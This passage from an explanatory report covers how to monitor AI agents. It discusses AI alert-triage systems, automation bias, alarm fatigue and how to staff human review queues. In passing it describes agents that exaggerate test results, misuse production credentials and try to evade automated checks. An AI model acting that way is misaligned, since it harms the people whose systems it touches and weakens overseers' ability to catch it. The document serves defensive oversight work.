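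All five approaches also closed too many alerts. Attacks made up 18.0% of the sample, but none of the five sent more than 14.0% of alerts to analysts. Even if every alert it escalated had been an attack, each approach would have missed at least 50 attack alerts. Four of them retrieved fewer records before closing an alert than before escalating one, even though nobody would check the closed alerts.

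The researchers' own system, AIDA, divides the work between four agents. One plans what evidence to gather and proposes a decision, and another carries out the searches. A third challenges the proposal from a separate context so that it doesn't inherit the first agent's reasoning. The fourth decides between the proposal and the challenge, asks for another round if important evidence is missing, and requires stronger evidence to close an alert than to escalate it. This fourth agent corrected 31 wrong proposals and overturned no correct ones.

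AIDA missed 7 of the 225 attack alerts, or 3.1%. Its published scores imply that it escalated about 12 of the 1,022 harmless alerts, a false-alarm rate of about 1.2%. At the same rates, in a queue of 10,000 alerts where 1 in 1,000 is an attack, AIDA would find nearly all ten attacks and send analysts about 117 false alerts, a precision of about 8%. Cutting the queue from 10,000 alerts to about 127 would still be very useful.

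But this sample may have been easy. It came from one attack scenario, which the researchers chose because it had the fewest alerts of the eight available. Two detection rules about web-server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and no harmless alerts. Escalating everything from those two rules and closing everything else would have missed 5 attack alerts, fewer than AIDA missed, with no needless escalations.

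Only someone who had seen the answers could have written that instruction, so it isn't a serious alternative to AIDA. But it means the sample contained very few cases where an attack and a harmless event set off the same rule, the hardest kind to triage. Only two of the attack alerts came from the intruder gaining higher privileges, which is probably the step a company would most want to catch. AIDA could have missed both and still had a miss rate of 3.1%.

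AIDA also did well with Qwen3.5 9B, a small model that anyone can download, reaching an F1 score of 0.952. F1 combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

This could mean that how an investigation is organised matters more than the size of the model. It could also mean that the alerts were easy.

In *CORTEX*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2025) used a more realistic dataset of several thousand investigations from companies' live systems. It covers more than ten scenarios and includes the steps analysts took and the answers their tools returned. The CORTEX system assigns each alert to one or more procedures, such as checking a suspicious login or a change of credentials. Specialised agents then query the relevant records. If any procedure gives a reason to act, the system escalates the alert.

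Compared with a single agent using the same tools, CORTEX raised the F1 score on alerts that needed action from 0.66 to 0.78 and cut the reported false-positive rate from 24.9% to 14.2%. It also used more than five times as much text, and the median time per alert rose from 45 to 152 seconds. That is quick compared with a human investigation, but it would be far too slow for checking every command before an agent runs it.

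Wei and colleagues don't report how many real attacks CORTEX missed. Its F1 score of 0.78 requires a recall of at least 64%, so it could have missed up to 36% of the alerts that needed action. They describe the false-positive rate as calculated on alerts that the system marked as needing no action when the correct answer was different. Taken literally, this definition counts missed attacks. If the figure is the share of closed alerts that CORTEX closed wrongly, about one closure in seven was a mistake.

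CORTEX also labels alerts "undetermined" when there is too little evidence to decide, and counts them as needing no action. This is close to treating an empty search as a sign of innocence, the habit that Tsegai and colleagues found so damaging. A company that lets CORTEX close alerts should send the undetermined ones to a person instead.

Four of the seven researchers work for Fluency Security, a company that sells security products. They acknowledge that CORTEX may do worse on unfamiliar data, when its tools return incomplete information, or when an attacker plants instructions in what it reads. They also cite AACT, an earlier system that learned from analysts' past decisions how to close harmless alerts automatically, as an example of reducing work while missing few attacks. But they warn that systems like it can fail on new patterns and need a large, carefully maintained history of decisions.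 Few companies have such a history for AI agents.

### Severity, probability and exposure

Wrongly closing an alert matters much more in some cases than in others. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* rates agent failures by severity, probability and exposure, and the same ratings can be used to separate these cases. Severity is how bad one occurrence would be, probability is how likely the failure is, and exposure is roughly how much it could affect. The same faulty command has little exposure in one developer's test folder and a great deal in a tool that every customer's agent uses.

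Multiplying the ratings together can send people to the wrong cases. Suppose agents write a slow database query in 1 session in 20, wasting $10 each time, and delete a customer's database in 1 session in 10 million, at a cost of $1 million. The average loss per session is 50 cents for the slow queries and 10 cents for the deletions, so ranking by average loss puts the slow queries first.

That order is right for deciding what engineers should fix next, but wrong for deciding which alerts a person should read today. A weekly count is enough for slow queries, while someone needs to know about a deletion immediately. The proposal avoids this mistake by reserving human review for severity levels 1 and 2. Doing so also avoids relying on the probability of very rare failures, which nobody can estimate well.

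Severity is hard to rate because somebody has to do it before knowing what happened. In the credentials case, the log entry looks the same whether the file holds a test password or the production key. If an AI model guesses that it is a test password and gives the alert a low rating, no person will see it, so the rating has the same effect as closing the alert. A safer rule is to assume the worse possibility until outside evidence rules it out. A register of which keys open which systems would settle this case without a model's judgement.

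### Which decisions AI can make alone

The invented company can work out, for each layer, how long people would take to recheck every session it closed, assuming they spend ten minutes on each session and recognise every bad one.

| Layer | Sessions closed a day | Hours to reread them | Bad sessions found | Hours per bad session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 949,906 | 158,000 | 1 | 158,000 |
| Second | 49,000 | 8,200 | 5 | 1,650 |
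| Third | 955 | 159 | 5 | 34 |

In the first two layers, AI has to close sessions on its own because having people review them would be far too expensive. The evidence supports this as long as the company keeps sampling the closed sessions and accepts that some bad ones will get through.

In the third layer, by contrast, the company can let AI close minor alerts and have people confirm the closure of severe ones. Thirty-four hours of skilled work is a lot for finding an agent that exaggerated its test results, but very little for finding one that took a production key. If a tenth of the third layer's closures involve severe alerts, confirming them takes 16 hours a day, or two people.

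AI can also gather evidence, sort the queue and escalate cases without asking anyone. When it escalates a harmless case, it uses some computing power or a few minutes of a reviewer's time, and the reviewer can see the mistake.

Current evidence doesn't justify letting AI close severe alerts on its own. Ordinary designs missed at least 40% of attack alerts, the one design that did much better did so in only one, rather easy scenario, and neither CORTEX nor OpenAI's system has a published miss rate. AI also shouldn't lower a severe alert's rating on its own without outside evidence. Nor should it create standing exceptions on its own, because one wrong exception closes every later alert of the same kind.

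A company that wanted to hand these closures over to the AI too could plant severe cases in its live queue and count how many the AI closes. Thirty planted cases with no misses would show only that the miss rate was probably below 10%. Showing that it was probably below 1% would take about 300 cases with no misses.

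## How people judge alerts

If the invented company had people confirm the severe alerts that its third layer closes, they would spend about 34 hours reading for each bad session they found. That figure assumes they recognise every bad session they open. The case for keeping a person as the final reviewer depends on much the same assumption, and studies of radiologists, baggage screeners and security analysts give good reason to doubt it.

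Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system's alerts, or on the absence of alerts, without adequate checking. In the credentials case, an alert might describe a test password as a production key, and a reviewer might stop the session and replace the credential without looking at the project's instructions. If the file does hold the production key but the monitor raises no alert, a developer might accept the agent's work because nothing was flagged. People can also make the opposite mistake and dismiss a correct alert because they trust the monitor too little.

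### Compliance and reliance

In *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler distinguish two responses to an alarm system. Compliance is the tendency to do what an alert calls for, and reliance is the tendency to take no action when there is no alert.

In principle, a reviewer's compliance with alerts should depend on the monitor's precision, and their reliance on its silence should depend on how often that silence is correct. At the invented company's lowest threshold, about 1 in 103 alerts is correct, and about 1 in 495,000 unflagged sessions should have been flagged. An ideal reviewer would therefore doubt almost every alert and trust almost every unflagged session. More false alarms would reduce only this reviewer's compliance, and more misses would reduce only their reliance.

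People don't keep compliance and reliance entirely separate. In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) gave 32 students two tasks at once. The students steadied a drifting ball with a joystick while watching a deliberately hard-to-read gauge, and pressed a key when the gauge left its safe range. The gauge did so in 40 of the 80 trials. One group had no help. The others heard spoken alerts from an automated aid, and knew in advance whether the aid would be perfect, prone to false alarms or prone to misses.

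| Aid | Real failures announced | False alarms | Average response time | Response time after a correct alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.82 s | – |
| Perfect | 40 of 40 | 0 | 0.42 s | 0.41 s |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 of 40 | 32 | 1.91 s | 1.69 s |
| Prone to misses | 8 of 40 | 0 | 0.88 s | 0.37 s |

Both imperfect aids were right on 60% of trials, but the false alarms did more harm than the misses. Students who got false alarms took more than twice as long to respond as students with no aid. They probably checked the gauge before answering, yet they still agreed with 35% of the false alarms. The misses had no measurable effect on compliance. When the miss-prone aid raised an alert, students responded as quickly as they did with the perfect aid.

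Misses weakened reliance, as Meyer's theory predicts. Students with the miss-prone aid kept watching the gauge themselves and caught about 95% of the failures it missed, but they steadied the ball less well than students with the perfect aid. Surprisingly, false alarms weakened reliance too. The false-alarm-prone aid never missed a failure, so its users could have ignored the gauge whenever the aid was silent. They kept checking the gauge anyway, and their joystick performance suffered.

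Each group in the analysis had only seven or eight students, and reading a gauge takes much less time than reading an agent's log. A reviewer who needs ten minutes to check an alert can't double-check everything the way the students did.

One explanation Dixon and colleagues offer is that people notice a false alarm as soon as they check it but may never notice a miss. In the experiment, the screen flashed red after every wrong answer, so the students learned about misses within seconds. The explanation may matter a great deal for agents, because someone reviewing agent alerts finds false alarms all day but might not hear about a miss until months later. Experience will tend to make that reviewer trust the alerts less while still assuming that no alert means no problem.

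*99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) provides a hint of this in its survey of 20 people who work in security operations centres, the teams that watch companies' systems for attacks. Fourteen agreed that their tools often raise false alarms and two disagreed. Five agreed that the tools often miss attacks, six disagreed and nine were neutral. The tools may miss little, but analysts would also give these answers if they rarely found out what the tools had missed.

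### Alarm fatigue

Alarm fatigue is the loss of sensitivity that comes from hearing too many false or irrelevant alarms. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) is a study of every alarm from the bedside monitors of 461 patients in five intensive care units at the University of California, San Francisco. In 31 days the monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms. Most were silent text messages, but 381,560 were audible, or 187 per bed per day, about one every eight minutes.

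Four nurse scientists checked 12,671 of the alarms, covering six kinds of heart-rhythm problem, and judged 88.8% of them false. One patient with a weak heart signal accounted for 5,725 of the checked alarms, but even if all of those were false, about 80% of the other patients' alarms were false too. Some false alarms had ordinary causes, such as toothbrushing, which can produce a signal that looks like a dangerous rhythm.

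Many of the correct alarms didn't require treatment either. There were 168 correct alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast heart rhythm that can be fatal, excluding those from one patient whose implanted device ended each episode. Only 12 of these episodes lasted at least 30 seconds, the point at which guidelines support drug treatment. Those 12 came from six patients, five of whom died.

The study counted alarms but did not measure how nurses responded, so it can't show that false alarms caused anybody to ignore a real one. Drew and colleagues cite a patient's death that was widely reported in 2010. The patient's monitor raised several low-heart-rate alarms before a cardiac arrest, but nobody on the unit recalled hearing them, and federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed. *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* also cites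 research in which nurses ignored alarms or inappropriately turned them off.

An overall false-alarm rate can mislead staff. In San Francisco, 96.7% of alarms for ventricular bradycardia, a slow rhythm, were false, but only 32.3% of alarms for ventricular fibrillation, which kills within minutes. A nurse who assumed that every alarm had the average chance of being real, about 11%, would badly underestimate the most urgent kind. The same could happen with agents if frequent false alerts about configuration files made reviewers slow to open rare, usually correct alerts about production keys.

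Security analysts have a similar problem. Alahmadi and colleagues followed their survey with interviews of 21 practitioners in seven operations centres. The "99%" in their title is one lead analyst's estimate of the share of alarms that are false. Most of those alarms were benign triggers, meaning the tool had correctly detected something harmless. For example, one customer sells a product called a "drop table", and every sale sets off an alarm because "drop table" is also a database command that attackers use. The analysts can't turn the alarm off, because a real attack could look the same.

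The interviews suggest that trust depends on more than the number of false alarms. Analysts had little respect for alarms from closed commercial products that didn't explain why an alarm had fired, but they respected alarms that combined evidence from several sources, often under rules they had written themselves. An AI monitor can attach an explanation to every alert, which should help, but a fluent explanation could also make people more likely to act on a wrong alert.

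Frequent false alarms don't always make people dismissive, either. An engineer at a company that monitors other firms' networks said that most analysts there were afraid not to pass an alarm on, so they passed on quite a lot. Customers then have to deal with the false alarms. All this comes from a small, mostly British group whom the researchers recruited through senior managers. The researchers also mention an earlier study in which analysts did not consider false alarms a significant problem.

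The 2013 data breach at Target, an American retailer, is a well-known case of correct security alerts that nobody acted on. The Senate Commerce Committee's *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014) describes how attackers installed malicious software on one of the company's servers on 30 November 2013 and updated it twice around midnight on 2 December. Target's detection system raised an urgent alert each time. The system could have deleted the software automatically, but the security team had not enabled this feature. Stolen data began to leave the network on 2 December, and Target's executives said they did not know about the breach until the Justice Department contacted them ten days later. The attackers stole the details of about 40 million payment cards.

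Alahmadi and colleagues add that a team in Bangalore saw the alert and escalated it to Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it. They suspect the staff there were sceptical of the new system, and say many operations centres switch off automatic responses for fear that a false alarm will disrupt the business. The committee's staff relied largely on press reports and outside analyses, and neither account gives the number of other alerts the team faced that week. Alarm fatigue is therefore a plausible explanation of Target's failure, but the evidence doesn't establish it.

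### Missing what is rare

People also miss rare things when no machine is involved. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed this in 2005 by varying how often an image contained the object people were looking for. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of the objects when half the images contained one, and 30% when 1% did.

Training doesn't remove the low-prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found it in radiologists and American airport screeners, and describes it as stubborn. Breast screening also involves searching for rare targets. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* puts the number of cancers at three or four for every 1,000 women screened in North America. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven ways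 researchers tried to reduce the effect, including making people respond more slowly and having two people search together. Only one helped people find more rare objects, and it also increased their false alarms.

Boredom may partly explain why people miss rare targets. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for a target that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. They attribute most of the misses on rare targets to wandering attention. If they are right, telling reviewers how serious a missed alert would be might not help much, because people don't choose to let their attention wander.

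Reading a log differs from searching an image, because a reviewer can follow a log step by step and an alert shows where to look. But if the miss rates from 2005 applied to the invented company, its reviewers would find more bad sessions with three layers than with a single monitor. The single monitor produces 10,097 alerts a day, of which 98, or about 1%, are correct. With a 30% miss rate, reviewers would recognise about 69 of the 98, even if they had time to read every alert. After three layers, 89 of the 139 sessions in the queue are bad, and with a 7% miss rate, reviewers would recognise about 83. The layers lose more bad sessions before anyone looks, but reviewers would miss fewer of the rest because bad sessions are common in what they read.

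The effect is reversed for the people who confirm the third layer's closures. Only about 5 of the 955 sessions it closes each day are bad. If reviewers miss 30% of the bad sessions, the time needed to find one rises from 34 hours to about 49. Someone doing this job could read for a week without finding a bad session, which is about the worst condition for staying alert.

Approving an agent's permission requests is just as monotonous, and Anthropic's approval figures suggest that a refusal is only weak evidence of danger. Claude Code's users refuse 3% of ordinary requests, and the paid testers refused 13.6% of dangerous ones. If both rates applied to the same people, they would be roughly four and a half times as likely to refuse a dangerous command as an ordinary one. For Anthropic's classifier, the same ratio is more than 200.

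Late in a long session, the testers refused dangerous commands only slightly more often than real users refuse commands of any kind. By then, an approval gave almost no information about whether the command was safe. The exact ratios don't mean much because the comparison mixes testers with real users, but a log of human approvals is still poor evidence that anyone checked the commands.

### Radiologists and wrong AI suggestions

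Mammography has produced some of the clearest experiments on automation bias, because researchers can choose images whose correct reading they already know. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists with different amounts of experience each assess 50 mammograms, aided by suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The radiologists used BI-RADS, the standard scale for reporting how suspicious a breast image looks (Diagnostic Imaging, *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*). When the suggested category was wrong, radiologists at every level of experience made significantly fewer correct assessments.

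The result is worrying because the radiologists had the whole image and were making a judgement they make in their ordinary work. A reviewer who reads an AI investigator's summary of an agent's session usually has less evidence, unless the reviewer also opens the log.

The same thing happened in a later experiment when the software found nothing. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that radiologists' median sensitivity, the medical term for recall, fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly suggested that there was no cancer. The radiologists also looked at the cancers less often and for less time. Some of the fall might be because the cancers that AI misses are also harder for people to see. But the eye movements suggest that the radiologists searched less carefully once the software had found nothing.

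This weakens the common argument that a person and a monitor will catch each other's mistakes. Suppose a monitor misses 20% of bad sessions and a person also reviews every session. If the person catches 71% of the bad sessions the monitor missed, the pair miss 5.8% of all bad sessions. If the lack of an alert lowers the person's catch rate to 39%, the pair miss 12.2%, more than twice as many. A company that multiplied the two miss rates from separate tests would greatly underestimate how many bad sessions the pair miss.

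Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, describe over-reliance as a recognised source of bad outcomes in many uses of computer support, so the problem is much older than current AI. But a wrong suggestion can now look more like expert work, because an AI investigator can produce a tidy timeline with a confident conclusion, while a gauge alarm only makes a noise.

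### The Swedish screening trial

The strongest evidence for combining people and AI also comes from mammography. In the Swedish MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each image, or to screening with AI. According to Lund University, the software gave each examination a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists would read it, and marked suspicious areas for them. A radiologist still looked at every woman's images.

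Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in January 2026, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. They measured interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening (or within two years of a woman's last one). These are the closest thing to a count of the cancers that screening missed. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it.

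There were 12% fewer interval cancers with AI-supported screening, and the cancer news site ecancer reported this as a 12% reduction. But a difference this size could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41), and the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The researchers had set out to show that AI-supported screening was no more than 20% worse, and the results met that standard.

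Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, a difference less likely to be due to chance (p = 0.031), and the false-alarm rate was 1.5% in both groups. These rates imply that screening with AI found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and that about 30% of positive results were correct, compared with 25%. According to AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*, AI reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44%, and no other randomised trial of AI-supported mammography screening has reported results.

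MASAI is consistent with the experiments that used wrong suggestions, because automation bias can be severe even when people do better overall with an AI than alone. The experiments show how people do when the AI is wrong, while the trial averages over all cases, including those where the AI was right. Suppose people are right 75% of the time when working alone, and that with an AI assistant they are right 95% of the time when it is right and 35% when it is wrong. The assistant then improves their overall accuracy as long as it is right in more than two thirds of cases.

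However, the average could hide a serious problem with agents, because an AI monitor's mistakes probably won't be spread evenly. The monitor may be right about nearly all familiar misbehaviour but wrong about most misbehaviour of a new kind, which is where a company most needs a person's independent judgement.

Several conditions helped MASAI succeed or made its success measurable, and monitoring of AI agents mostly lacks them:

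- **Known outcomes.** Many cancers that screening misses cause symptoms within two years, so the researchers could count them. A bad session that nobody notices may never come to light, and the company will go on recording it as harmless.
- **Trained readers.** Radiologists spend years learning to read these images. Agent monitoring has no comparable speciality yet, though security analysts bring some of the skills.
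- **A stable task.** Breast images change little from one year to the next, and a tumour doesn't alter its appearance to get past the software. Developers replace agents every few months, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to avoid automated checks.

The two systems also give AI different amounts of responsibility. In the invented company, the first two layers close nearly 999,000 sessions a day without a person seeing them. In MASAI, at least one human read every examination. The trial is therefore good evidence for letting AI decide which cases people should examine most closely, but much weaker evidence for letting it decide that a case needs no human review.

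### Security analysts with an AI assistant

*SOC Analyst Fatigue* (2025), from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, describes a test closer to agent monitoring. In the test, 148 participants investigated two security alerts, one about public access to cloud storage and one about failed logins. Some worked by hand and others used an assistant from the vendor Dropzone AI. With the assistant, 97% correctly decided whether the first alert needed further action, compared with 68% without it. On the second alert, the figures were 85% and 63%. The assisted group also finished the first investigation 45% faster and the second 61% faster.

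These large gains show that a good assistant helps, but the published summary reports no case in which the assistant gave wrong advice. If it was right both times, a participant who copied its conclusion without reading anything would have scored perfectly. The test therefore can't show whether people would notice when an assistant is wrong.

The Alliance also presents the results as evidence about fatigue. Participants covered fewer of the expected investigative steps on the second alert than on the first. The drop was 29% for those working by hand and 16% for those with the assistant. But two alerts are far less work than a normal shift, and the second may just have been harder. The summary also reads like marketing in places. It urges managers to put "an AI SOC analyst" into their process and reports that 94% of the product's users came away with a better opinion of AI. That better opinion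 could also make people less likely to check what the assistant tells them.

In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed 12 employees of a security operations centre real alarms from their own centre and asked them to judge, unaided, whether each indicated a genuine security problem. The employees were right in 83% of cases but could hardly ever justify their answers correctly.

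The 83% is imprecise because only 12 people took part, and it depends on the mix of true and false alarms. If 83% of the alarms had been false, someone who called every one false would have done equally well. The weak justifications are more troubling for plans to use people as a check on AI. Experienced staff may recognise a harmless alarm without being able to say how. But if a reviewer closes an alert about an agent and can't give the right reason, the next person to read the record can't tell whether the judgement was sound or a lucky guess.

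## How human review should be organised

Reviewers who can't explain their decisions are a poor check on a monitor. A good review procedure therefore requires reviewers to look at the evidence before they see the monitor's conclusion, and to leave a record that someone else can test.

### From the alert to a recorded outcome

An alert should show the original log entries, the rule the agent may have broken and the instructions it was working under. In the credentials case, these are the command that printed the file, the rule against using credentials the task doesn't need, and the instructions from the developer and the project. A reviewer can then see within a minute or two that the project requires the password, instead of having to trust the monitor's summary or find the rest of the evidence.

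Reviewers need context for each alert, mainly because harmless and harmful activity often differ only in context, but also because security analysts tend to distrust unexplained alarms. Investigating agents like OpenAI's can gather much of this context before the reviewer opens the alert.

The agent's instructions may be the hardest information to give reviewers, because many organisations never write down what an agent is allowed to do. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that OpenAI now requires an approved safety case for every research job in which a model works as an agent. A safety case is a documented argument that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. If it describes the job, a reviewer can compare the agent's behaviour with that description.

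The reviewer should then write down a provisional view, with a reason, before seeing the monitor's verdict, confidence score or recommended action. The reason for this step is that wrong suggestions misled even experienced radiologists in the mammography experiments. Those experiments measured the harm from wrong suggestions, but not how much of it this order of reading would prevent. The radiologists in the Swedish trial saw the software's marks and still did well. A company can test whether the step helps in its own queue by hiding the verdict on half its test alerts and comparing the results.

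Hiding the monitor's verdict doesn't fully work if reviewers know that the monitor escalated every alert they see. The invented company could also send them, unlabelled, the severe alerts that its third layer closed. There are about 96 of these a day, and only about 1 in 200 is bad. Reviewers who read only these would be likely to miss bad ones, because people miss the most when bad cases are rare. Adding the 139 escalated alerts makes a queue of 235, of which about 38% are bad, and reviewers can't infer the verdict from an alert being in the queue.

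Severity and reversibility should decide which alert comes first. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* borrows four severity levels from an American military safety standard and gives each a response:

| Level | Consequence | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1, catastrophic | Compromises the whole process | Stop automated work and escalate at once |
| 2, critical | Materially wrong results, or important findings missed | A person reviews it before anyone relies on the result |
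| 3, marginal | Worse but usable results | Periodic sampling |
| 4, negligible | Almost no effect | Automatic handling, or defer it |

The researchers tried the scheme on 220 runs of an agent system that processed synthetic accounting documents. Their monitors produced 10,453 findings, and the severity rule sent 243 of them to people. But 220 of those 243 were caused by a fault in the simulator, which counted hidden files as missing documents. The researchers had also planted an error in 100 of the runs, and the monitors' findings looked the same with the errors as without them. Sorting by severity shrank the review queue, but the test couldn't show that it put the right cases first.

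The case for using reversibility to order alerts also rests on judgement. Alerts should be ordered by how much harm a quick response can still prevent. If an agent has already deleted a database and its session has ended, the alert is severe, but a half-hour delay may change little. An alert about an agent that has just read a production key and is still running should come first, because the same delay could allow serious harm.

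An uncertain case that could be serious should go to a second reader who doesn't know what the first one thought. Suppose each reader misses 20% of such cases. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only 4%. If the second reader misses half of what the first one missed, the figure rises to 10%, and sharing the first reader's opinion would probably raise it further. The Swedish trial gives some support for using second readers selectively, because the software's risk score decided whether one radiologist or two would read an examination. But this may not carry over to agent logs, since radiologists are trained to read the same kind of image, while two people reading a log may both lack the same piece of local knowledge. The session should stay paused while the second reader works, because otherwise the agent may act before the review is finished.

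Every alert needs a recorded outcome: monitor error, harmless activity, trivial violation, serious violation or "undetermined". The last category lets reviewers avoid recording an activity as harmless just because they lack evidence. They should also record the evidence that decided the case. They can then use the record to make a correction, such as adding a new example for the monitor or an exception with an expiry date. In the accounting test, properly recording one outcome ("the simulator counts hidden files") would have removed 220 alerts, which would take about 73 hours to review separately at 20 minutes each.

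OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that when the company finds a way that a model fails, it often builds a fixed set of test tasks around that failure and runs them on later models. It also tracks flags during training to help it decide whether to continue. A company could use the same records to correct the monitor as well as the agent. Two precautions seem sensible, though both rest on judgement. The company should check a sample of the outcomes before training a monitor on them, so that the monitor doesn't learn the reviewers' mistakes. It should also keep some cases back for testing, since a monitor will score well on examples it has already seen. Alert outcomes don't cover behaviour the monitor never flagged, which a company can find only by sampling activity that raised no alert.

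### Checking the reviewers

A planted alert is one that a tester has put into the queue with a known answer. Some should contain real misbehaviour and others should be harmless, because otherwise a reviewer who stopped every session would get a perfect score.

If the invented company plants five harmful alerts a day, it has 150 results after a month. If reviewers catch 135 of them, their true catch rate is probably between 84% and 94%, which is precise enough to notice a serious decline. But a month's results are too few to rank individual reviewers. Each of the 13 reviewers would see only about 12 planted alerts, and a reviewer whose true catch rate is 90% has about a one in nine chance of missing three or more. In a typical month, one or two good reviewers would look careless by chance.

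Reviewers can also learn from planted alerts what they missed, because the software can show the answer immediately after the decision. They seldom find this out in their ordinary work.

Reviewers may learn to recognise planted alerts. OpenAI has a similar difficulty when it tests its models, because a test environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models can look artificial to the next. Reviewers will also notice if every planted alert involves the same fictional database. It is therefore best to base planted alerts on recorded incidents with the names and details changed, and testers should retire each one after a few uses. Someone on duty must also know which alerts are planted, so that a reviewer's correct decision to stop a fictional session doesn't interrupt real work.

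Some reviewers will resent being tested in secret. The company can reduce the distrust by telling everyone that planted alerts exist, and by examining the queue before blaming anybody for a poor month. If most people miss the same alert, the screen probably hid something they needed. This advice is a judgement about management, but it also has statistical support, because each reviewer sees so few planted alerts that a poor month is weak evidence about that person.

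In a re-review, a second person reads a closed case without seeing the first outcome. This catches mistakes on real alerts, including kinds that nobody thought to plant. If the invented company's reviewers miss 7% of the 89 bad sessions that reach them each day, they wrongly close about 6, along with the 50 harmless ones. Rereading all 56 takes about 19 hours, or roughly three hours per mistake if the second reader recognises them all. Rereading the third layer's closures at the same pace takes about 68 hours per bad session. Checking the reviewers takes much less time per mistake because so many of the alerts they see are real.

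Having a second reader recheck a random tenth of closed cases would be enough to measure the error rate over a month or two. The second reader will miss some of the errors the first one missed, so the true rate will be higher than the measured one.

Reviewers also need a limit on how long they review alerts at a stretch. In an experiment, Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, which suggests that reviewers should switch tasks before their attention fades. But reviewing an alert takes much longer than approving a command, which takes seconds, so the experiment doesn't show how many hours the limit should be. Two hours is a reasonable guess to start from. The company can then compare catch rates on planted alerts in the first and second hours and adjust the limit.

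Measuring reviewers' performance invites gaming. If a manager counts closed alerts per hour, reviewers will close alerts quickly. If only missed violations count against them, they will stop every action they review. Planting alerts for both violations and harmless actions, and reviewing some decisions a second time, will reveal both strategies. The company must also watch the teams that run the agents, because they have a reason to ask for lower severity ratings and broader exceptions. Either change should require a reviewer's approval.

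### Staffing the queue

After layered screening, 139 alerts a day reach human reviewers. Ten minutes is enough to read one, but writing a provisional view, checking the context and recording the outcome could easily double that. At 20 minutes each, reviewing a day's alerts takes about 46 hours of staff time.

If reviewers spend 70% of their time on alerts, an eight-hour shift provides 5.6 hours of review, so the company needs nine shifts a day, rather than six, to provide 48 hours of review. Over a seven-day week, that is work for at least 13 full-time people, before allowing for holidays and sickness.

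The spare 30% keeps the queue short. Alerts don't arrive at even intervals. When several come together a queue forms, and only spare capacity can clear it. Reviewers can't make up for this by working ahead in quiet periods, because they can't review an alert that doesn't exist yet. For one reviewer, the queueing formula that applies to alerts arriving at random can be written as

average wait = time per review × utilisation ÷ (1 − utilisation)

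Utilisation is the share of available time that reviews take up. As utilisation approaches 100%, the wait grows without limit. If each review takes 20 minutes, the average wait is 47 minutes at 70% utilisation, three hours at 90% and 33 hours at 99%.

Several reviewers sharing one queue do better, because an alert waits only when all of them are busy. If the invented company's alerts arrive at random around the clock, the same theory gives these waits:

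| Reviewers on duty | Shifts a day | Utilisation | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 97% | 4.5 hours |
| 3 | 9 | 64% | 8 minutes |
| 4 | 12 | 48% | 1.5 minutes |

Adding a third reviewer cuts the average wait by more than four hours, and adding a fourth cuts it by only about six more minutes. With two reviewers, an agent could do a great deal of damage in the hours before anyone opened the alert, even though a manager might call the team efficient because both reviewers are busy 97% of the time. Reviewing severe alerts first spares them most of this wait, as long as the severity ratings are right.

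These figures assume that alerts are unrelated, but often they aren't. Suppose a faulty software update makes 60 agents fail in the same way, and all 60 raise alerts within a few minutes. Three reviewers can handle nine alerts an hour, but nearly six ordinary alerts also arrive each hour, so they reduce the backlog by about three an hour and take 19 hours to clear it.

One person should investigate those 60 alerts as a group instead of reviewing them one at a time. Software can group alerts that share a cause, a tool or a target. The investigator should still read the most severe alert and a few random ones, because a real attack could be among the failures. The burst itself may also be the most important evidence. If 60 agents suddenly contact the same server, someone needs to find out why they are all doing it, but 60 separate reviewers might each close an alert that looks minor. The case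 for grouping rests mainly on this reasoning and the arithmetic.

Reading 14 alerts a second time, reviewing five planted ones and re-reviewing about six closed cases adds a little over eight hours of work a day, which brings the total to ten shifts. Confirming the third layer's 96 severe closures at the same pace would take another 32 hours and bring the total to sixteen.

The most common objection is cost. At $100 an hour, sixteen shifts cost $12,800 a day, or about 1.3 cents for each of the company's million sessions, which a large developer can afford.

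The objection is much stronger for a small firm, because keeping one person on duty at all hours takes more than four full-time employees, even if there are no alerts. A firm that runs 20 sessions a day would do better to let software pause anything suspicious overnight and have someone review it in the morning. It would lose a few hours of an agent's work but wouldn't have to pay for round-the-clock staff.

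### The power to stop work

A reviewer who finds an agent misusing a production key must be able to pause the session without asking anyone. Asking permission delays the decision, usually when delay does the most harm. Permission may also never come, as when Target's team in Bangalore passed its alert to Minneapolis and nobody there acted.

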